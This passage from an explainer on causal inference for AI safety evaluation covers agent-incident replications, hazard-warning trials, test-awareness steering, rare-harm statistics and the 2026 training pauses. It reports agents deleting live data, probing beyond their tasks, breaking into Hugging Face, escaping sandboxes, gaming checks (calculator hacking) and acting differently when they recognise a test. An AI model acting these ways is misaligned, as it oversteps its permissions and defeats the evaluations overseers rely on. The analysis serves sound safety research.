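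Even a perfect replication can't establish why a particular incident happened. Researchers could show that a shared database leads today's agents to delete data, but Replit's agent may have done so for another reason, because it may have run on a different model, after a conversation that nobody published.

Safety filters complicate comparisons between models. Wang and colleagues later tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Anthropic's filter returned empty replies in 30 replications and a setup error ruled out 15 more. On the remaining 63, the sixth model caused harm in 12% of runs, and the first five did so in 15% to 35%. The 12% rate applies only where the filter didn't block the model. Counting the 30 blocked replications as harmless lowers the rate to about 8%, which is closer to what a customer using the model with its filter would see, although that customer would get no work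 done in the blocked cases.

### A trial of hazard warnings

ROGUE-AI also tested a safety measure. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 replications in which it had done harm most reliably and changed one thing at a time, for example by adding a warning note after every tool output. They used a neutral note of the same length as a placebo, to separate the effect of the warning from that of extra text.

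| What changed | Runs with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note | 83% to 98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to do the task exists | 67% to 100% |
| The task also names the safe way | 17% to 60% |

Telling an agent that its tests use the live database reduced harm somewhat. Telling it that the tests would therefore delete the live data reduced harm much more, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs. A neutral note had almost no effect, so the content of the warning must explain most of the reduction.

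The people who wrote these notes already knew what the hazard was, but a developer's warning system would have to find hazards before it could warn about them. The trial therefore estimates the effect of do(correct warning), while a developer can only choose do(install a warning system). If a correct warning cuts harm from 90% to 40% and the system spots 30% of hazards (both invented figures), harm falls only to 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 90% = 75%, not counting any tasks that agents abandon because of false warnings.

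Requiring a simulated user to confirm important actions prevented all harm in 135 runs, but it also lowered the task completion rate. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. Customers who dislike the lower completion rate might switch confirmation off, which an offline test doesn't capture.

Researchers can also restart an agent partway through a run, which is impossible with a patient. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs and reran the model from just before the first harmful action, five times with nothing changed and five times after each of several edits. At least one edit removed the harm in 118 runs, most often by showing the hazard or by dropping the request for the harmful step. More than one edit worked in 62 runs, so the shares of harm that different causes explain can add up to more than 100%. In 42 runs,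 the model repeated the harmful action even with a warning in the last tool output before it.

Repeated runs are less useful when agents affect one another. In the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. Wang and colleagues recreated that first step with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help. When it listed a read-only mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted. The probability of such a difference by chance is 0.0003 under a standard test, but that test assumes the agents acted independently. All 35 had read other agents' posts, so one early post could have prompted the rest. Only whole groups are independent of one another, so a firm conclusion would need many groups with a message board and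 many with a mirror.

### Following agents without assigning their behaviour

Some behaviours are hard to assign in an experiment without changing what they mean. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) argue that an agent that opens extra files because somebody told it to be curious shows obedience rather than curiosity. They borrowed the design of the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 100,000 American nurses and recorded who smoked and who later fell ill.

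The cohort consisted of 200 agents built on nine models, and each agent did the same 18 data-analysis tasks. The researchers used "curiosity" to mean opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need, and "probing" to mean going beyond the assignment, for instance by listing other folders or inspecting the machine. The agents knew which files they needed but had no instructions on whether to open the others. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the 3,600 task runs and probing in 18%.

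Jiang and Colditz found that once an agent had been curious in a task, its odds of later probing were 1.96 times as high as if it had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55), after adjusting for the model, the task and how many commands the agent had already run. They estimate that preventing curiosity would prevent 25% of probing (5% to 38%) if the association is causal. A standard approximation of this share multiplies the proportion of probing that followed curiosity by 1 − 1/1.96, or 0.49, so the 25% implies that roughly half of all probing came after curiosity in the same task.

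Adjusting for the model deals with capability, but agents on the same model still behave differently. In a second cohort, two agents on the same model doing the same task got one right and one wrong answer in 19% of pairs. Whatever makes such agents diverge could also confound curiosity with probing:

- An agent may decide early on to survey its surroundings, and then open spare files and list other folders as part of one plan.
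- A model may get stuck on a particular task and search everywhere for help. Jiang and Colditz adjusted for the model and for the task, but apparently not for each combination of the two.
- Agents kept a notebook between tasks, so a note about something interesting could lead to both behaviours later.

If probing is rare at any single command, the odds ratio of 1.96 approximates a risk ratio, and its E-value is 1.96 + √(1.96 × 0.96) = 3.33. The E-value for the lower end of the interval, 1.08, is only 1.37, so a confounder associated with both behaviours by risk ratios of 1.37 could bring that end down to 1. An early decision to look around could easily be that strongly associated with both.

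Changes over time don't show whether curiosity causes probing either. Curiosity fell from 32% of the first six tasks to 19% of the later twelve, while probing stayed between 17% and 19%. If curiosity caused a quarter of probing, probing should have fallen by only about an eighth, which is an odds ratio of roughly 0.98 per task. The observed odds ratio was 0.98, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.01, so the data fit both that prediction and no change. Every agent did the tasks in the same order, so nobody can separate the effect of experience from the effect of the later tasks being different.

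### Is limiting file access the same as removing curiosity?

Jiang and Colditz suggest that limiting which files an agent can open could avoid about one in four probing events. The 25% refers to a world in which agents aren't curious, which a limit on file access may not produce. If an agent opens spare files because it has decided to look around, locking the files leaves that decision in place:

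spare files opened ← decision to look around → probing

The limit might even increase measured probing, because the study counts trying something that the environment blocks as probing. An agent that would have harmlessly opened a spare file would now run into a lock and add to the count. Deleting the spare files would avoid this problem but would be a different intervention. Blocking access to everything outside the task folder would also be a different intervention, and it could stop probing directly, whether or not curiosity causes it.

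To compare these options, researchers could randomly give half of the agents a folder without spare files and count how often each half probes. They could also use ROGUE-AI's method of stopping a run just after an agent opens a spare file, replacing the file's contents with neutral text in some copies of the run, and letting every copy continue. If the copies with neutral text probed less, something in the file was prompting the probing. Otherwise, the decision to look around would be a more likely cause.

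### Carrying a result from a test to deployment

Random assignment makes a result valid for the setting of the experiment. Applying the result elsewhere requires further assumptions, which Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call licences to transport. They complain that researchers seldom state these assumptions, because doing so attracts criticism, and prefer to list threats to a study's generality, which looks prudent.

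Their tool is the selection diagram, an ordinary causal diagram with extra nodes that mark where two settings differ. If agents meet hazards more often in tests than at work, an extra node S has an arrow into the hazard. If S has no arrow into harm, the analyst is assuming that an agent facing a given hazard is as likely to cause harm in one setting as in the other. The effect of a safety measure s in deployment is then

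P*(h | do(s)) = Σz P(h | do(s), z) P*(z)

where z is the presence or absence of the hazard and the asterisk marks deployment. The experiment supplies the first factor, and observing deployment supplies the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning cuts harm from 90% to 40% when there is a hazard, that harm never happens otherwise, and that one task in 500 at work has a hazard. Then the warning prevents 100 cases of harm per 100,000 tasks, lowering the number from 180 to 80.

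In a small check of whether the ROGUE-AI results carry over to products that programmers use, Wang and colleagues ran ten of the replications in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 runs, compared with 3 and 4 of 30 for the same models in the researchers' own, simpler software. All the harm in the products came from one replication, which involved files that existed only as placeholders. The similar rates support using the simpler software as a stand-in for the products, at least for these two models and for destructive mistakes, but the products ran on invented data with nobody supervising them.

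The settings may also differ in whether the model recognises that it is being tested. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) includes an example with the right shape, in which two populations differ in how an intermediate variable depends on the treatment. Here the treatment is a safety measure and the intermediate variable is recognition, r. If nothing confounds these relationships, the formula becomes

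P*(h | do(s)) = Σr P(h | do(s), r) P*(r | s)

As an invented example, suppose a model causes harm in 2% of runs when it takes the situation for a test and in 10% when it doesn't. Safety training leaves these rates alone but makes the model better at spotting tests:

| | Test runs it takes for tests | Harm in tests | Real tasks it takes for tests | Harm in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 8.4% | 5% | 9.6% |
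| After training | 60% | 5.2% | 5% | 9.6% |

The training appears to prevent more than a third of the harm, but it prevents none in deployment. Randomly choosing which copies of the model get the training wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the training does reduce harm in tests.

### Experiments that change test recognition

An analyst can't get the 2% and the 10% just by sorting runs by whether the model mentioned a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found that the model QwQ-32B carried out harmful requests in 16.4% of cases where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 38.8% of cases where it didn't. They think this is because the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful. The harmfulness of the request would then be a common cause of suspicion and refusal.

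To remove that arrow, they changed recognition themselves. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One version in each pair had realistic details, such as web addresses, and the other had obviously made-up ones. They then found the pattern of internal activity that accompanied suspicion in each of three models and edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken it. Weakening it lowered the share of QwQ's answers to these requests that showed suspicion from 17.7% to 0.8%, and strengthening it raised the share to 57.9%.

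In tasks that required tools, more suspicion made models carry out more harmful requests when the details were made up. When the details were realistic, the effect varied by model, and less suspicion doubled Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful actions. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in compliance on their own paired requests or on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

One explanation is that a model that recognises a test can conclude that the user is checking whether it refuses, which gives it a reason to refuse, or that nothing real is at stake, which gives it a reason to comply. The edits changed both beliefs, since weakening suspicion in QwQ also cut how often it recognised a made-up scenario, from 32.0% to 7.3%. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) makes a similar distinction in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. When the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability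 to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries. Like "safety measure", "recognises a test" therefore covers several things with different effects.

Other experiments disagree about how much recognition matters:

- *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening test awareness in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B lowered its self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%, while weakening it changed almost nothing. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, both edits lowered the score.
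- Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about being tested and found that this changed how often models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).
- Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) made similar changes to the reasoning of open models and found only a limited effect on benchmark behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites this result and calls the evidence as a whole mixed.
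- In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more, according to a talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

The Qwen3-30B result is a reason for caution about the method. If editing a model to be either more or less aware of being tested lowers the score, the disruption caused by the edit may matter more than the change in awareness. Researchers could check this with an equally large edit unrelated to tests, which would serve as a control like ROGUE-AI's neutral note.

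Researchers also need to change a model's recognition that it is being tested, not just the words that express it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to add type hints (labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment. They resampled one model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test, yet the model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Recognition affected the words and the behaviour separately, so removing the words left the behaviour in place. A developer who trains a model to stop mentioning tests may therefore lose a warning sign without making the test results more accurate.

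When a model recognizes that it is being tested, it can look either safer or less safe than it is. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models and found that presenting a harmful request as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Although they warn that tests overstate safety, this result suggests that an obviously artificial test could understate how often a model refuses real requests. Of 140 comparisons on HarmBench, 21 were statistically significant, while about 7 would be expected by chance at the usual threshold if the framing had no effect. The effect therefore seems real but far from universal.

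No single correction can therefore turn a test result into an estimate for deployment, and better tests may help more. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that models' recognition of a test depends on how plausible the task is, and that it disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed metacognitive instructions from the prompt. If such a change succeeds, it removes the arrow from S to recognition in a selection diagram.

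### How far past behaviour limits future behaviour

Bellot and colleagues work out which decisions an agent's past behaviour rules out in a new setting, without assuming that the agent will behave the same way there. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to bring the most utility, and that it is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it.

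Their example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments shows why this isn't enough. Suppose patients start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models of the disease can predict every outcome seen so far equally well but disagree about which treatment is better for these patients. An observer who has only seen the system's past decisions can't tell which model it uses.

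In the simplest version of their theorem, utility Y lies between 0 and 1, and the new setting fixes some condition at the value z. The observer can rule out a decision d′ if there is another decision d for which

P_d(z) × E_d(Y | z) > P_d′(z) × E_d′(Y | z) + 1 − P_d′(z)

P_d(z) is how often the condition had the value z when the agent chose d, and E_d(Y | z) is the average utility in those cases. The left side is the lowest average utility d could have, which occurs if the utility is 0 whenever the condition has another value. The right side is the highest average utility d′ could have, which occurs if the utility is 1 whenever the condition has another value.

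For example, suppose z held in 90% of past cases, and in those cases d had an average utility of 0.8 and d′ of 0.2. The left side is 0.72 and the right side 0.28, so the agent won't choose d′. If z held in only 30% of cases, the sides are 0.24 and 0.76, and the observer can't rule out either decision.

Let z mean "nothing suggests a test", and assume z is equally common under both decisions. Even if d always had a utility of 1 when z held and d′ always had 0, the inequality would require z to hold in more than half of the observed runs. So if a model recognises most of its tests, its behaviour in them can't rule out any decision in deployment without further assumptions, however many tests there are.

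Bellot and colleagues prove that experiments in several settings can tighten these limits. If researchers can make tests convincingly realistic and decide at random which runs look real, they no longer have to guess what the agent would have done in the artificial-looking runs if they had looked real. But if researchers know only that some part of the setting will change, and not how, past behaviour doesn't rule out anything the agent might do.

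The range for the medical system's preference also widens when the assumptions hold only approximately. If the system's beliefs about outcomes can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation (a measure of the distance between probability distributions), the range is −0.55 to +0.88, compared with −0.4 to +0.8 earlier. If the system instead pursues something that usually coincides with the patient's health, and the two agree in at least 90% of the cases where the patient is healthy, the range is −0.64 to +0.82. With no known connection between the two, it is −1 to +1.

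## Rare harms and small samples

More records from the same settings wouldn't narrow the range for the medical system's preference or the worst-case bounds for a safeguard that every capable model has. These effects aren't identified, so an analyst needs a different kind of data or stronger assumptions.

An effect can also be identified and still be impossible to estimate from the available data. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to decide which of 200 deployments get a filter, and one in 10,000 unfiltered deployments causes harm. The coin toss removes confounding, so with enough deployments the developer could estimate the effect precisely. But with 200, there will almost certainly be no harm in either group, whether the filter prevents all harm or none.

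### When no harm has occurred

A clean record still limits how common harm can be. If each trial independently causes harm with probability p, the chance of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming that their operations had no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 3%.

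Ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about three million trials without any harm. If harm occurs once, it takes about 4.7 million.

Nearly half of the ROGUE-AI replications produced no harm in the main runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 20% after 15 harmless runs and about 11% after 30. An agent that repeats the reported mistake one time in ten could pass such a test.

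*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out that the rule applies to subgroups too. If 3,000 of the three million trials were conversations with teenagers, the limit for teenagers is one in 1,000. The trials must also be independent, so a million conversations generated from 100 templates may be closer to 100 trials than to a million.

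### Detecting a reduction in harm

Showing that a safety measure reduces harm usually takes more data than showing that harm is rare. The power of a study is the probability that it finds a statistically significant difference if the true effect has a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

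where p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates without and with the measure. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 2% to 1%, n is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases per group. For a fall from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, it is about 23.5 million.

In both studies, the researchers would expect about 47 cases of harm without the measure and 23 with it. Detecting a halving takes about 70 cases, however rare the harm is, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of cases. A developer might tolerate that many stolen passwords, but nobody should run the experiment if the harm is death.

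Studies that are too small also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 500 cases per group, a study has only about 25% power to detect the fall from 2% to 1%. The observed fall would usually have to be around 1.5 percentage points to count as significant, so readers who see only the significant results will think the measure works better than it does.

### Many runs of one model are not many models

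Researchers can run an AI model thousands of times cheaply, but those runs mostly provide information about that model. In an invented example, the average model causes harm in 10% of runs, and models' true rates vary around this average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical error in the estimated average, depends far more on the number of models than on the number of runs:

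| Sample | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 5 models, 1,000 runs each | 2.3 points |
| 5 models, 1 million runs each | 2.2 points |
| 10 models, 1,000 runs each | 1.6 points |

An analyst who treated the 5,000 runs in the first row as independent would calculate a standard error of only 0.4 points. This mistake is worse for rare failures. If researchers test five randomly chosen models and find all of them harmless, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful models is still 45%, however many runs they use.

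The sample needed depends on the question. A hospital that has already chosen a model needs many runs of that model and has little use for runs of other models. A regulator who wants to know whether a safety measure will work on next year's models needs a sample of models.

Such samples are small, and the models in them resemble one another. The 22 models in Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks came from only nine developers, with six from OpenAI alone. Besides the correlation that vanished when the sample grew from seven models to 18, the correlation between specificity on R-Judge and scores on MMLU fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 among 20. Even if the models were independent, researchers would need about 85 of them for 80% power to detect a true correlation of 0.3.

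### A randomised trial that left the answer open

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly gave 153 people either internet access alone or internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks without human guidance, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used the models. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help, not whether safeguards would have prevented that help.

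The main outcome was completing three of the tasks. Four of 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Random assignment had removed confounding, but too few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the rate they observed without the models, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. By the formula above, detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as they had.

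Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. It estimated that the models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Someone could play down the danger by quoting the p-value of 0.759 for the main outcome, or play it up by quoting the 85.5%. The researchers conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This is a little too strong, since both intervals include a 2.6-fold increase.

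One difference in success rates did reach significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with the models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). Among all participants, the figures were 68.8% and 55.3% (p = 0.059). But attendance came after random assignment, so selecting people by it can reintroduce confounding. For example, if the models kept some struggling participants from giving up, the two groups of regular attenders would differ in ability. It is reassuring that 64 people in each group attended regularly, but the two sets of people may still have differed.

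The evidence was clearer for speed and partial progress. Among all participants, those with the models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier (p = 0.02). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with the models was ahead on 21 of them. Many more people complete a step than a whole sequence, so this comparison is more precise, but it measures partial progress rather than the ability to complete the whole sequence.

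### Counting near misses instead

AI developers can similarly count events that are more common than harm. An agent that tries to delete a live database but lacks the permission has had a near miss, and a company might log hundreds of these for every real loss. Seventy dangerous actions would be enough to detect a halving in their frequency, and most of them would do no damage. Failures in safety tests are even easier to collect. Medical researchers call a measure that substitutes for the harm itself a surrogate endpoint, and some surrogates have misled them badly.

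After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, so the surrogate measure, fewer irregular beats, had improved before the comparison began. After an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%).

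*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. The paradox isn't unique to heart drugs. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* also lists rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose, among treatments that later proved harmful.

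*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions that Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging this danger. Here they are with dangerous actions by an AI agent as the surrogate:

- Might the safety measure cause harm in some way that doesn't go through dangerous actions? Staff who trust the measure may stop making backups, so each deletion that still happens does more damage.
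- Might the association between dangerous actions and harm be due to confounding? Careless companies may have more of both, in which case preventing the actions would prevent less harm than the association suggests.
- Might the measure prevent dangerous actions in different cases from those in which dangerous actions lead to harm?

The third problem can produce the paradox even when dangerous actions really do cause harm. In this invented example, a measure sends staff an alert whenever an agent does something unusual. This works well for agents that only have test data. Staff who supervise agents with live data get so many alerts that they miss the important ones:

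| | Dangerous actions without the measure | Dangerous actions with it | Harm without it | Harm with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 agents with test data | 450 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 agents with live data | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| All agents | 470 | 130 | 10 | 20 |

In the example, dangerous actions fall by 72% while harm doubles, even though the measure affects harm only through dangerous actions and a dangerous action never makes harm less likely. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) shows that to exclude the surrogate paradox, the surrogate's average effect on the outcome has to exceed a certain threshold, not just be positive. Counting only agents with live data would have revealed the problem in the example.

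A substitute is safest when the diagram is a simple chain,

safety measure → dangerous actions → harm

with no other path from the measure to harm, no common cause of dangerous actions and harm, and similar effects in all the cases that matter. Even then, an analyst can't convert a fall in dangerous actions into a fall in harm without knowing how often the actions lead to harm. If that share stays constant, halving the actions halves the harm. If it more than doubles, because the measure stops only clumsy attempts, for instance, the total harm goes up.

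Test failures don't fit this chain, because failing a test doesn't harm anyone. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* contrasts medical treatments that affect survival through the surrogate with treatments that affect the two independently. A test score is a useful surrogate only if whatever improves the score also changes how the model behaves in use.

### Extrapolating from tests to rare behaviour

Researchers can also try to predict rare failures from how close a model comes to failing. A prompt that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one in one of every 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability, p, for each prompt in a test, which is informative even if no answer in the test was harmful. They convert it to a score,

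ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of how rare it is. In a test with 1,000 prompts, about one prompt in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, two in 1,000 score as high as the second, and so on. Under fairly general conditions, the mathematics of extreme values predicts that these points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line to one in 100,000 gives a forecast for the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts.

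Jones and colleagues tried this with tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. These results depend on the test and deployment prompts coming from the same source.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found larger errors on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that a test can miss a rare kind of prompt. In one of their constructed examples, 0.32% of prompts are attacks optimised against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. If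 a model's response to ordinary prompts carries little information about its response to the attacks, no method of extrapolating from the test can help.

One proposal is to train the model so that its worst failures lie on the line used to forecast them. In two constructed settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60 and also reduced the worst-case risk. But a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing a secret only after the part of its answer that the score covers.

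Another approach is to produce harmful answers on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and corrects for how much more likely these versions are to give harmful answers. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it fails, but it estimates the risk of a given prompt, so someone still has to think of the prompt.

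In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compare forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they take the beginnings of real conversations with an older model and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

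Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The correlation overstates how accurate the predictions were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to predict the rates that change this much, but nobody knows in advance which those will be.

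Williams and colleagues' worst prediction was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering might fix.

Better engineering won't remove the limit that sample size imposes. The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, the same limit the rule of three gives for 100,000 harmless replies. If a model wrote 100 million replies a day (an invented figure), a behaviour just below the threshold would occur almost 3,000 times a day.

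### How much the prior decides

When there are few trials and no harm, the estimated risk depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. Bayesian statisticians express this belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the risk. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Using this prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* harms in *a* + *b* trials. After *r* harms in *n* new trials, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*).

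Suppose three new AI systems have gone into use without causing harm. An analyst who started with Beta(1, 99) now has Beta(1, 102) and estimates the risk from the next one at 1/103, or about 1%. An analyst who started with Beta(1, 9) estimates it at 1/13, or about 8%:

| Prior | Before any trials | After 3 harmless trials | After 1,000 harmless trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.97% | 0.09% |
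| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 7.7% | 0.10% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 20% | 0.10% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 12.5% | 0.05% |

If a regulator banned any system with an estimated risk above 5%, the first analyst would allow the next release and the second wouldn't. The second analyst's estimate would fall to 5% after ten harmless releases, and to 1%, where the first analyst started, after 90. After 1,000 trials the two would nearly agree, but developers don't release that many systems of a new kind.

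The last two rows are priors that statisticians often use to avoid taking a position, yet their estimates still differ by a factor of two after 1,000 trials. Both also give a 50% chance that the risk is above one half, which hardly anyone believes about a new drug or a new AI model. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that no prior is neutral when an event has never occurred, and recommend using whatever is known about similar cases. Their example is a new X-ray dye that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. A prior based on the old dye, which harmed 0.15% of patients, lowers that limit to 0.11%.

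Choosing a pessimistic prior to be safe can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the highest plausible false alarm rate at 3 in 13,000, which gives about a 2% chance that she was ill. A best estimate of 1 in 14,000 gives 5.3%. The pessimistic figure for the test therefore made the illness look less likely. A developer who deliberately overstates a new monitoring system's false alarm rate would make the same mistake, and might ignore the first real alarm.

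## One industry and no comparison group

A pause in training, a national law and an industry-wide rule each happen once. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, nobody could observe what would have happened if it had continued, so nobody could count the incidents the pause prevented. An analyst has to find a substitute for that missing comparison, such as the same company a few months earlier, a rival that didn't pause, or traces in the company's logs.

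### Interference between developers

When we compare developers that have a safeguard with developers that don't, we assume each developer's harm depends only on its own safeguard. Statisticians call a failure of this assumption interference. For example, people who get a vaccine also protect their unvaccinated neighbours, so comparing the two groups can make the vaccine look less useful than it is.

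With AI, the error can go the other way. Take ten developers, each with 100 cases of misuse a month when nobody has a filter (the numbers are invented). A filter stops 60 of a developer's 100 cases, and the people it stops go to an unfiltered model if there is one, and succeed there:

| Who has the filter | Cases per filtered developer | Cases per unfiltered developer | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
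| Nobody | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| Five developers | 40 | 160 | 1,000 |
| All ten | 40 | – | 400 |

The five filters have prevented no cases, but an analyst who has only the middle row would conclude that the filter prevents 120 per developer. Requiring all ten developers to have the filter would prevent 60 cases each, because misusers couldn't switch to a developer without it. The comparison is therefore wrong about both policies, and more months of the same data wouldn't correct it.

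In a causal diagram, interference is an arrow from one developer's safeguard to harm at another developer. With ten developers, harm at the first depends on all ten safeguard settings, H₁(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀). If each safeguard is a filter that is either on or off, there are 1,024 possible combinations, and we observe only one at a time.

Safeguards can also spread to rivals. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After learning that OpenAI's models had escaped from a sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs, Anthropic also strengthened its own sandboxes. If OpenAI's disclosure made both companies safer, comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would understate the benefit.

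A pause may also help rivals catch up, which is the worry behind the race models discussed earlier. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic once committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control, but rolled this back in February 2026. In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned that pauses could leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. These statements show that developers expect interference, but they don't show how much harm it causes.

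The usual remedy is to compare whole groups that don't affect one another, such as villages in a vaccine trial. But customers can switch AI models in minutes and developers read one another's reports, so the smallest group that contains all the effects may be the whole industry.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, several developers found that their own models had reached real systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, but the stops differed in what they covered:

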